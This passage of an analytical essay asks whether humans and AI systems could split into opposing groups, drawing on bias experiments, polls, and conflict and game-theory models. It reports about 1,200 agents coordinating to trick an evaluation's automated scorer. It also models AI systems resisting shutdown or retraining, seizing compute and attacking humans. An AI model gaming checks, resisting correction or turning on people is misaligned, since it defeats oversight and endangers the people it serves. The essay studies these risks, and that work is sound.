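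These results weaken the case that AI systems already side with one another, but they also suggest how that might begin. Agents that saw AI systems repeatedly favour one another over humans might copy them. Copying would also produce loyalty to a company or a country if that was what the agents saw.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) compared the human/AI divide directly with two others. The researchers gave 12 openly available models questions with one correct answer, along with the answers of seven other participants, who had all chosen the same wrong answer. When the models were not told who the participants were, they switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3 per cent of the time. The table shows the results when the researchers labelled the participants.

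| Division | Followed own group | Followed other group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colours | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 points |
| Family of models | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 points |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 points |

The models followed other AI systems somewhat more than unlabelled participants, which supports the premise. But they did not clearly discount humans, and the distinction between humans and AI affected whom they followed less than the distinction between model families, or even between Blue and Green. People in a similar experiment in 1990 went along with their own group 58 per cent of the time and with the other group 8 per cent, a far larger difference than any in the table. When the models reasoned before answering, most of the group effects disappeared. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to humans may explain why the models did not discount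 them. Alternatively, the models may have assumed that the unlabelled participants were human.

Models also don't consistently trust either humans or algorithms more. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, had eight models rate their trust in human experts and algorithms from 1 to 100. Every model rated human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. But when the models saw the records of a human and an algorithm and had to bet on one of them, they chose the algorithm more often, although each was the better predictor in half of the trials. It is also unclear whether a language model and an algorithm that predicts air traffic belong to the same group.

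### A shared taste in prose

The best-known evidence that AI systems favour their own kind comes from Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*. They collected 109 product descriptions, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries, all written by humans, and had five language models write their own versions. The same models then compared human and AI versions in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. Thirteen research assistants made some of the same choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often the models and the assistants chose the item with the AI-written text.

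| Item | Writer | Models' choices | Human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

For products, humans preferred the AI texts clearly less often than the models did, which suggests that better writing alone doesn't explain the models' preference, though only six people judged each kind of item. Laurito and colleagues call the result a form of discrimination against humans, and warn that people who can't pay for AI writing help could lose business to those who can.

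However, nobody told the models which texts came from AI systems, so the experiment shows a preference for a style rather than loyalty to a group. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to see whether each model liked its own writing best. Żatuchin, whose company measures how AI systems describe brands, estimated this extra preference at 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. All five models chose products with GPT-4's descriptions at least 77 per cent of the time. In this one respect, AI systems from rival developers resemble one another more than they resemble humans.

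Later studies of other tasks have mixed results. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied models that screen job applicants. According to TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, such models may prefer résumés they wrote themselves to those written by humans or competing AI systems. That preference would divide AI systems by model. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no strong preference for AI-written text in the setting it tested, even when the writing and judging models came from the same family. Żatuchin also cites a study of 20 models in which eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down.

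Humans could lose jobs and sales because of a shared taste among AI systems, even if no AI system resents humans. Such a taste is therefore better evidence that humans might develop a grievance than that AI systems have one.

### Unfair offers, unequal pay and grinding work

AI systems reject some unequal divisions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A player who cared only about money would accept 2 out of 10. Studies summarised in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) find that people often refuse such offers, and so do language models unless the researcher tells them to be purely rational. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) compares fifteen studies and finds that models are generally fairer or more cooperative than people. In one of these studies, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time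 in a game where humans cooperated 37 per cent of the time.

An AI system can refuse a bad offer without resenting the position of AI systems as a class. In Chen's experiments with groups of unequal wealth, agents in the poorer group did not leave it unprompted, even when the move was free. Stewart, by contrast, expects members of a worse-off group to switch where switching is easy. On the weaker models, many agents joined the richer group if it invited them. The agents may have been loyal to their group, or the wealth gap may not have affected their choices.

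Imas, Hall and Nguyen ran the closest test of whether bad treatment makes AI systems feel wronged. They told each AI agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had it summarise a technical document. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and varied four conditions independently.

| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Workload | Quick acceptance with clear feedback, or five to six rounds of unexplained rejection |
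| Manager's tone | Respectful, or curt and hierarchical |
| Pay | Equal, by performance, by coin toss, or more for a human-operated system |
| Stakes | None mentioned, or a warning that the company might shut down and replace poor performers |

Afterwards each agent rated political statements from 1 to 7. Agents that had done the grinding work rated the system as less legitimate and agreed more that society needs radical restructuring. The shift was 2 to 5 per cent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. Even this was a fairly large effect by the usual statistical standard, up to 0.6 standard deviations for Claude, because a model's answers vary little from session to session. Claude, unlike the other two models, also became more favourable to trade unions and redistribution, and agreed more that AI companies owe their models fair treatment.

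Neither unequal pay nor a rude manager had a large effect on the agents' attitudes. One of the pay schemes gave more to a human-operated system, so the experiment included a small version of inequality between humans and AI systems. This is only weak evidence against the premise, because the agents had nothing to spend their credits on, and a person might not mind an unequal share of worthless tokens either.

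The effect of the grinding work is also hard to interpret. Those agents did more revision, but their manager also rejected adequate work without giving a reason, so they may have reacted more to the unexplained rejections than to the extra work. That would fit Sakstrup and Bartusevičius's finding that unjust treatment predicts political violence while economic position does not.

### Whose complaint is it?

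Imas and colleagues think the agents took on a persona rather than holding sincere political opinions. A language model learns to continue a text in a way that fits, and further training makes it write as a helpful assistant. If the text so far describes a worker whose manager keeps rejecting good work, a fitting continuation is one such a worker might write.

The three researchers differ on where the persona comes from. In Lichtenberg (2026), *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork*, Andrew Hall attributes it to Reddit, where many users complain about their jobs and about capitalism. Alex Imas thinks nobody can trace it to one source among so much human writing. Jeremy Nguyen suggests that long work without reward naturally leads to Marxist language, although the weak effect of unequal pay surprised him.

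On any of these accounts, the agents' complaints mostly follow the line between workers and employers. A disgruntled worker on Reddit is a human who resents a boss, and a model writing as this character has more in common with human workers than with payroll software. Training data also includes many stories about machines that rebel against humanity, so a different context could produce a character who sees the divide as one between humans and AIs. A few of the outputs, such as "We are not just disposable code," came close to this.

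The complaints matter even if they are a performance, because a model that acts as a resentful worker might do worse work or sabotage it. The character can also carry over to later sessions. In a smaller follow-up, Imas and colleagues had agents write notes for their successors. New agents with easy work expressed more radical views if they read notes by agents that had done the grinding work, even though the notes rarely mentioned politics.

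But nobody has yet shown that the attitudes change what agents do. Hall told Lichtenberg in March 2026 that there was no gap between what agents say and what they do, but by June said in Gilson (2026), *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, that the lab still wanted to connect the results to actual behaviour. The researchers also saw signs that some agents knew they were in an experiment. The evidence so far shows that certain conditions make models write like aggrieved people, and that unequal shares are not an important one.

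### Organising without a cause

AI systems may organise more easily than they develop a shared resentment. In human rebellions, each person has to guess whether others will join. Copies of one model that receive the same information can expect to reach the same decision, which removes much of the collective-action problem. This advantage weakens when models differ, and a revolt by AI systems as a class would have to include models from rival developers, which have different training and instructions.

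Early language models were poor at coordinating even in simple games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* describes a study in which GPT-4 and other models did well when they only had to look after themselves, but worse than humans in a game where both players had to settle on the same choice. But in 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated during an evaluation, mainly to find ways to trick the evaluation's automated scorer (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

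AI systems can therefore organise on a large scale, at least when they have similar tasks. But wanting to cheat on a test is not clearly a grievance. In Stewart's theory, shared resentment gives people a reason to organise, whereas a common obstacle was enough for these agents.

### Conflict without grievance

An AI system could also fight humans without comparing itself with them or believing that it deserves what it is fighting for. If it has a goal, it has a reason to resist being shut down, because shutdown would usually prevent it from reaching that goal. If it needs more compute and humans hold it, it has a reason to take some.

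Suppose humans and an AI system share 100 units of compute. In the table, a goal gives the system a motive for conflict if the goal requires more compute than the system has, while a sense of injustice gives it a motive if humans have more compute than it does.

| Needs | Has | Humans have | Motive from its goal | Motive from injustice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 | No | Yes |
| 60 | 50 | 50 | Yes | No |
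| 60 | 10 | 90 | Yes | Yes |

A system that cared only about its goal would be content in the first row, where inequality is greatest, but would want more in the second, where the shares are equal. The ultimatum game similarly separates the two motives, since only a player who cares about fairness would give up 2 units to stop someone else from getting 8.

War destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, so even a side with a motive to fight may do better by settling. In 1995, James Fearon set out this reasoning for wars between states. Suppose the AI system has a 40 per cent chance of winning everything, and a fight would destroy 20 of the 100 units. The system can expect 0.4 × 80, or 32 units, from fighting, and humans can expect 48. Any peaceful division that gave the system between 32 and 52 units would leave both sides better off than fighting.

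They might fight anyway if they misjudge their chances. If the system wrongly believes that it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it will demand at least 56 units. Humans still want at least 48, so the two demands add up to more than 100. They might also fight if the balance of power is changing. If the system's chance really will be 70 per cent next year, humans could then expect only 24 units from a fight, so the system could force them to accept little more than that. It might promise not to, but if nobody can enforce the promise, humans have a reason to attack while they can still expect 48. The calculation doesn't depend on either side thinking that the other has treated it unfairly.

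AI systems could fight one another for the same reasons. A company might run two copies of one model, telling one to cut the company's computing bill and the other to train the best possible successor. The copies would have the same legal rights and the same owner, so there would be no inequality between them to resent. But the first would want to switch off chips that the second wanted to use. If the company gave them enough freedom, they might hide resources from each other or try to recruit staff against each other. If the recruiting worked, each side would include both humans and AI.

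## Human grievances about AI and whom they are directed at

Humans could also start a conflict with AI systems. They hold the legal rights and own the compute, so they have much to lose. In Cederman and colleagues' data, richer groups also fight more, and Africans who expected their lives to get worse were the most likely to have used political violence. Humans might also end up with less than AI systems. In either case, they could blame AI systems or the people who build, buy and regulate them.

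### How humans could fall behind

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose influence even if no AI system tries to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Companies and governments also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep people educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

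AI could end the dependence one decision at a time. If a firm refuses to replace a clerk with an AI system that costs less, works all night and is easy to copy, it loses business to a rival that accepts. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of American output for over a century. If that share shrinks, people have less to spend, so producers have less reason to make what people want. Strikes lose force because production continues without the strikers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies that earn those profits can spend them on lobbying for further replacement of workers.

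Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If an economy's output grows from 100 units to 1,000 while the share that humans direct falls from all of it to a fifth, humans are disempowered only in relative terms. They have 200 units, twice as much as before, but little say over the economy as a whole. If AI systems also compete for land and energy and make necessities four times as expensive, the 200 units buy only what 50 used to, and the disempowerment is absolute.

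In Ted Gurr's terms, only the absolute version is clearly a loss. People who are twice as rich may not feel deprived, even as the gap between them and the AI economy grows. Prosperity could therefore delay the grievance until strikes and votes have lost much of their power.

The argument depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios in general for assuming that technical progress will be uninterrupted. The American labour market also showed little sign of mass replacement of workers in early 2026. According to Fortune (2026), unemployment was 4.3 per cent in March, roughly its level before the pandemic, and Yale's Budget Lab found nothing unusual in its monthly measures of jobs exposed to AI. Most of the grievance about jobs therefore concerns expected losses.

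### Whom Americans blame

In a May 2026 survey of 2,064 American adults by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, 65 per cent said AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens a few weeks earlier, 64 per cent expected fewer jobs, but only 36 per cent of those in work were very or somewhat concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. Much of the worry is thus about workers in general, and Stewart's theory is about shared grievances of this kind.

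Many people distrust AI companies' motives. When CBS News asked what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging the use of AI, 78 per cent of respondents said the companies wanted to replace human workers, and the same share said the companies wanted more power for themselves. Large majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed with both. But 71 per cent of respondents also thought the companies wanted scientific and medical advances.

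People also blame employers and the government. *The Majority of Employees See 'AI Layoffs' As an Excuse* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026) reports a Harris poll in which nearly 70 per cent of workers thought employers often used AI as an excuse for cutting costs. In the CBS poll, 67 per cent doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, including 80 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans.

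Some of the anger is about wealth. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) says people's main fears include lost jobs, higher electricity rates and further enrichment of the wealthy. Gizmodo reports a poll by Blue Rose Research in which 55 per cent agreed that tech companies should be financially responsible for the American jobs AI eliminates. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that the firm's AI survey was designed to find messages that help Democrats. The objection is partly fair, because the statement also condemned "unlimited profits", a phrase that invites agreement. But CBS asked plainer questions and also found widespread suspicion of the companies.

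Many people also dislike and distrust AI itself. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 26 per cent viewed AI positively and 46 per cent negatively. In YouGov's survey, 64 per cent had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions. Neither result shows that people see AI systems as opponents, since people can dislike or distrust a product and blame the company that made it.

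None of these questions made people choose among AI systems, companies, employers and the government. Someone could blame all four, so the percentages do not show which one people blame most.

Opinions about AI's moral standing may also indicate whom people blame. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* reports an Economist/YouGov poll in which 83 per cent agreed with a statement, adapted from Pope Leo XIV, that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Anyone who believes this has a reason to hold an AI system's makers responsible for what it does. Views on rights are more mixed. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of American adults, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69 per cent supported a ban on developing it.

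AI was far from the main grievance in early 2026. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked it 30th of 40 issues by importance to Americans, although its importance was rising faster than that of any other issue. In the same research, 64 per cent of respondents thought America was rigged for the elite, which is a complaint about other humans that AI could easily intensify.

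### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings that house the chips AI runs on. They favoured limits in 40 of them, approving 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejecting 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The approved measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

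These places are not a random sample of the country, because twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio and a town is more likely to hold a vote if its residents are already arguing about a project. But opposition is also common elsewhere. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether they would support or oppose new data centres in their area. Sixty-one per cent were opposed, up from 49 per cent in the spring.

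The voters' reasons were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI's expansion, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) mentions utility costs and pollution. Some of the measures would also apply to a factory. Bonatesta reports that voters in Grove City, Ohio, must now approve any development that covers more than 50 acres or needs more than 20 megawatts of power or half a million gallons of water a day.

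The Annenberg survey gives better evidence that the opposition is not mainly hostility to AI. The table compares people by how often they used AI in the past month.

| Use of AI | Expect AI to be bad for the country | Oppose data centres in their area |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 64% |
| Once to a few times | 40% | 60% |
| Many times or almost daily | 29% | 60% |

Frequent users are much more positive about AI than non-users, but they are almost as opposed to having a data centre nearby. Over time, opposition to data centres also rose by 12 points, while the share expecting AI to harm the country fell only slightly, from 42 to 39 per cent.

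The votes may still make compute scarcer for AI systems. A system whose goal required more chips would have reason to resist such limits, even if the voters cared only about their electricity bills.

### Anger at firms and the human/AI line

A dispute between a town and a data centre company is a dispute among humans. It divides the company's owners, executives and builders from residents who don't want to pay for the company's electricity. Workers and employers are divided in a similar way. In a Milken-Harris poll reported by Fortune, 68 per cent of business leaders but only 27 per cent of workers expected to be better off in five years.

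Whether such a dispute also cuts across the human/AI line depends on whom the AI systems work for. In the example population of 100 humans and 100 AI agents, five humans control all the compute. Suppose these five want to build a data centre and the other 95 humans oppose it. The table shows Selway's cross-cuttingness index for the dispute and the human/AI line, counting each agent on the side it works for.

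| Agents working for the five | Agents working for the 95 | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.05 |

In the top row, the opponents use AI as much as the owners do, perhaps to draft leaflets and study planning law, so the dispute cuts completely across the human/AI line. In the bottom row, every agent works for the owners, so nearly all the humans are on one side and all the AI systems are on the other. The conflict then falls almost entirely along the human/AI line, although the 95 may not object to AI itself.

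The top row is now closer to the truth for ordinary users, since many people who oppose data centres use AI often. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario would move society towards the bottom row if people lost the income to pay for their own AI systems while companies used more and more of them.

### Robots and human solidarity

For humans to become one side in a conflict, they would have to feel some loyalty to humans in general. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, tested whether thinking about robots produces such loyalty. They reasoned that differences of race or religion might seem smaller next to the difference between a human and a machine. Their six studies had more than 3,000 participants in total.

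In one experiment, 599 people rated how they would feel about immigrants and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation in roles such as doctor, politician or their child's spouse. Half of them also rated a humanoid robot, and this half rated the human groups about 8 points higher on a scale from 1 to 100 than the other half did. The difference may come from comparing the groups with a robot rather than from solidarity with them.

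In another experiment, 729 people acted as treasurer of an imaginary community and handed out bonuses. When all its members were human, participants gave Black workers on average $4.67 less than white workers. When some members were robots, the difference was $1.29, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between Asian and white workers also narrowed, but not by a statistically significant amount.

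Jackson and colleagues then measured solidarity directly by showing 607 people pairs of circles labelled "You" and "Humanity" and asking which pair, from separate to fully overlapping, best described them. People who had just read about the rise of robots felt about two thirds of a step closer to humanity on a six-step scale and rated other human groups more favourably. The effect was similar for white, Black and Hispanic participants. In an earlier experiment, writing about robots also made people identify with more groups but did not reduce prejudice overall.

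Across all six studies, prejudice fell by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the experiments measured this within minutes. Over decades, the relationship seems to be reversed. Jackson and colleagues also compared 37 countries and found that prejudice had grown more in those that automated fastest, partly because unemployment had risen.

Later research also points to division between groups of people. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found in 2020 that Americans and Europeans who worried more about automation viewed immigrants more negatively. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* links such fears to competition for jobs, where many native-born workers see immigrants as a threat.

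Jackson and colleagues suggest that whether automation unites or divides people depends on how they picture it. People see a humanoid robot as a member of another group, which makes other humans seem more alike. They see a self-checkout counter as an economic change, and those who lose work to it may blame immigrants. People can see AI in 2026 either way. A chatbot that talks like a person might encourage human solidarity, while a data centre or a round of layoffs is more likely to turn people against one another.

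### Signs that people see AI systems as the other side

If people began to treat AI systems themselves as opponents, their reactions should depend less on who owns a system and whom it serves. The table compares the reactions we would expect from each kind of grievance.

| Situation | If people oppose the firms | If people oppose AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| The workers own the AI system that replaces them | Much less anger | Nearly as much anger |
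| A trade union uses AI to bargain with an employer | Members welcome it | Members object |
| One developer's model causes a serious accident | People blame that developer | People blame all AI systems |
| A rival country's AI systems escape its control | People think the rival deserves it | People offer to help |

Researchers could test the top row by describing the same layoffs to randomly assigned groups of people, varying only who owned the AI system, and asking everyone to divide the blame among the system, its developer, the employer and the government. If the system's share stayed high regardless of who owned it, people would be treating it as more than a tool of its owner.

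Blame alone would not make the divide between humans and AI a full cleavage in Crulli and Emanuele's strict sense. People would also have to consider the divide important, identify with humans as a group and have an organisation that took up the cause. The demand for human control comes closest to such a cause. In an October 2026 poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A Minnesota truck driver told reporters that people relate to the film *Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity, but his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

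"Human control" can also mean control by the public rather than a few companies, so support for it does not show which side people think they are on. A common human cause has not replaced national loyalties, either. In the same poll, nearly half of Americans said it was highly important for the government to make sure the country could compete with China in AI.

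## Whether reducing the inequality would reduce the risk

If inequality between groups makes conflict more likely, reducing it should make conflict less likely. Malaysia and Northern Ireland tried this, and both are now much more peaceful. Nobody has tried it between humans and AI systems on any scale, so the argument in that case rests mainly on a theoretical model.

### Malaysia after 1969

In May 1969, days after opposition parties with mostly Chinese support gained seats in an election, Malays and Chinese fought in Kuala Lumpur. The official death toll was 196, most of them Chinese. Two years later the government introduced the New Economic Policy to reduce poverty and break the link between ethnic group and occupation. The policy favoured the bumiputera, meaning Malays and other indigenous peoples, who make up about two thirds of the population. The government wanted them to own 30 per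 cent of company capital. It reserved 95 per cent of new farmland for Malays, set university quotas and gave Malays cheaper credit.

| Measure | 1970 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Bumiputera income as a ratio of Chinese income | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Bumiputera share ownership as a ratio of Chinese | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Bumiputera share of registered professionals | 8% | 47% |

The income gap narrowed most in the first ten years. In 2005 Chinese incomes were still more than 1.6 times Malay incomes, according to Stewart and colleagues.

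Malaysia has not had another riot on the scale of 1969. But the peace began when the policy had barely started, so the smaller gap cannot be the whole explanation. The promise of a smaller gap may have mattered, since expectations seem to affect political violence more than present hardship does. Malays also dominated the government throughout, which gave their leaders little reason to rebel. After the riots the government suspended parliament for almost two years, banned public challenges to Malay privileges and brought several opposition parties into its coalition.

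Rapid economic growth also helped, because Malays could catch up without the Chinese becoming poorer. If average Chinese income had doubled from 100 to 200, Malay income would have had to rise from 42 to 114 to reach the ratio of 0.57. The absolute gap would still have grown, from 58 to 86.

### Northern Ireland

In 1976 the British Parliament banned religious discrimination by employers in Northern Ireland, and a 1989 law made all but the smallest employers monitor how many Catholics and Protestants they employed. The British government and the European Union also reserved contracts for firms that did not discriminate. Other reforms covered housing and education. Stewart compares the two communities before and after these reforms using ratios, where 1 means equality.

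| Ratio of Catholics to Protestants | Late 1970s | Late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Share with high incomes | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Higher education | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Share in homes with three or more rooms | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Political reform came later. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, unionist parties, whose voters are mostly Protestant, share the government with nationalist parties, whose voters are mostly Catholic. From 2001 to 2011 the police recruited equal numbers of Catholics and others, which raised the Catholic share of officers from about 8 to 30 per cent.

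Stewart thinks the smaller gaps were probably an important reason for the peace. This is plausible, but the timing fits only partly. The conflict killed about 3,500 people, and yearly deaths fell from nearly 500 in 1972 to about 110 in 1977, before the reforms could have had much effect. The fighting then continued for two decades while the gaps narrowed. By the 1990s, the British army and the Irish Republican Army (IRA) both had reason to doubt that they could win. The IRA's political ally, Sinn Féin, was winning votes, and the British, Irish and American governments were pressing for a settlement. The power-sharing government later collapsed several times, including from 2002 to 2007, without a return to war. Peace therefore did not depend on power-sharing working continuously, although the prospect of it had helped bring the parties to an agreement.

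### Inclusion across many countries

Evidence from comparisons of many countries is stronger for sharing power than for narrowing economic gaps. *Predicting the Decline of Ethnic Civil War* (2017), by Lars-Erik Cederman, Kristian Gleditsch and Julian Wucherpfennig, found that Ted Gurr was right to claim in 2000 that ethnic wars were becoming rarer. It also found that governments' concessions to ethnic groups, including legal rights, regional autonomy and a share of central power, could plausibly explain much of the decline. Democratisation and peacekeeping also contributed.

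However, governments choose which groups to include, which affects the comparison. Inclusion will look more effective than it is if they mostly include groups that were unlikely to rebel anyway, and less effective than it is if they mostly include the most dangerous groups to placate them.

Narrowing an economic gap can also make conflict worse, as Selway warns in his 2017 review. Two of the eight Indonesian studies he describes found more violence where groups were more equal. One possible reason is that more equal groups compete for the same work. For example, a group of labourers and a group of shopkeepers may have little to fight over until the labourers' children want to open shops.

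### Backlash and fixed labels

Stewart distinguishes direct policies, such as a university quota for one group, from indirect ones, such as extra spending on a poor region. Direct policies work faster, but they anger people who do not qualify and make everyone's prospects depend on a group label. She recommends that direct policies normally have a time limit. In Malaysia, opposition to the policy and corruption in how officials carried it out both grew over the years.

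Stewart attributes the Tamil rebellion in Sri Lanka, the usual example of backlash, to the combination of quotas, political exclusion and the lower status of the Tamil language. If she is right, a government can more safely take some economic advantages away from a group when it protects that group's political position and culture.

The evidence on whether such policies harden group labels is mixed. Among the countries where Stewart's research centre surveyed attitudes, Malaysia had the fewest relationships across ethnic lines and the most negative views of other groups. But those views were most negative in rural areas, where the policy had achieved least. Malaysia may also have adopted the policy because relations were already bad.

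Power-sharing can write group labels into law. Bosnia's constitution, part of the 1995 peace agreement, reserves the three seats of the presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminated against two citizens, one Roma and one Jewish, who could not stand for election. The political scientist Arend Lijphart favours guaranteed places for each group, while Donald Horowitz prefers rules that reward politicians for seeking votes outside their own group.

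Giving rights to AI systems as a class would be a direct policy. It would add to the laws that distinguish humans from AI systems, and many humans already expect people to lose jobs to AI. Delaware's draft law is closer to an indirect policy because it would give powers to one kind of company rather than to AI systems in general.

### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that legal rights for AI systems would protect humans. They consider future systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners'. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain such a system because, for example, one that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The system has good reason to resist, and if it did, the police and perhaps the army would support the company. The system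 might therefore treat humans in general as opponents, although only the company gains from the shutdown.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AI systems. Each side can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower it permanently. Shutting down or retraining AI systems counts as an attack by humans. A higher payoff means a side achieves more of its goals.

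| AI systems | Humans | Payoff to AI systems | Payoff to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Leave alone | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Attack | Leave alone | 5,000 | 0 |
| Leave alone | Attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Attack | Attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If humans leave AI systems alone, the AI systems get 3,000 by leaving humans alone and 5,000 by attacking. If humans attack, the AI systems get nothing by holding back and 1,000 by attacking too. The AI systems do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

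The result depends on how much a one-sided attack yields. If it yielded 2,500 instead of 5,000, neither side would want to attack an opponent it trusted to stay peaceful. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions produce different games, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is widely used to model conflict and is the hardest case to solve.

Like Fearon's reasoning about war, this argument rests on incentives, not resentment. In it, both sides attack even though their payoffs are identical, so dividing resources more equally would not by itself bring peace.

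### Protection from harm

Suppose the law banned needless deletion and retraining but still let owners make AI systems work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans who exploit obedient AI systems get a payoff of 3,500, and the AI systems get 1,500. The AI systems obey because fighting would bring them only 1,000, and humans keep exploiting them because leaving them alone would bring humans only 3,000. This outcome is peaceful, but if humans became kinder and left the AI systems alone, the AI systems would do best by attacking, which would bring them 5,000 instead of 3,000.

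The arrangement is also fragile. It works only if AI systems receive more than 1,000 and humans keep more than 3,000, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999, no protection of this kind could prevent conflict. AI systems would also have reason to doubt the protection would last, since humans would gain by withdrawing it.

### How trade could keep the peace

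Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue for damage. A contract not to fight would be useless, because the loser of a war would have no court to turn to. But the rights would make ordinary trade possible. An AI system could design a vaccine in return for computing time and sue if the buyer did not pay. Without property rights, the system's owner could seize the payment, and without the right to sue for damage, humans could force the system to accept any terms by threatening to destroy it.

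In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 a side could gain by attacking. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking.

Trade can give both sides a reason to keep the peace even if they gain unequally. If humans gained 30 from each trade and AI systems gained 3, the AI systems would have the same incentive to keep the peace as if both sides gained 3, even as the gap between the two grew. Under Stewart's theory, that growing gap would be a danger. In Salib and Goldstein's model, it does no harm unless it also changes what a side could gain by attacking.

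There is some evidence from humans that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But trade does not guarantee peace, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

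### When trade is not enough

The figure of 1,667 trades counts future gains at full value, but people usually value them less than present ones, partly because the future is uncertain. Salib and Goldstein write that allowing for this would generally just mean more trades were needed. But it can also mean that no number of trades is enough. If each trade has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last, perhaps because a new government might cancel AI systems' rights, each side can expect 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if that chance is below 0.06 per cent.

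The table applies this reasoning to AI systems, assuming that humans remain peaceful. The first two rows use the payoffs in the article, and the others vary them.

| Situation | Gain per trade | Expected trades | Total from trade | Gain from attack | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure rights | 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | Trade |
| Less secure rights | 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | Attack |
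| AI systems need humans less | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | Attack |
| The same, but attack is costlier | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | Trade |

Humans could make an attack riskier for AI systems with an off switch, even one that worked only some of the time. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI systems seized power.

Even with secure rights, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. When trade is worth 6,000, AI systems should trade only if they think the chance of a human attack is below 50 per cent, and that threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent when trade is worth 5,001. Trade can therefore fail for lack of trust even when it would be better for everyone. This is why Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights before AI systems are dangerous. Humans would then be giving up something valuable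 when nobody could force them to, which would make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

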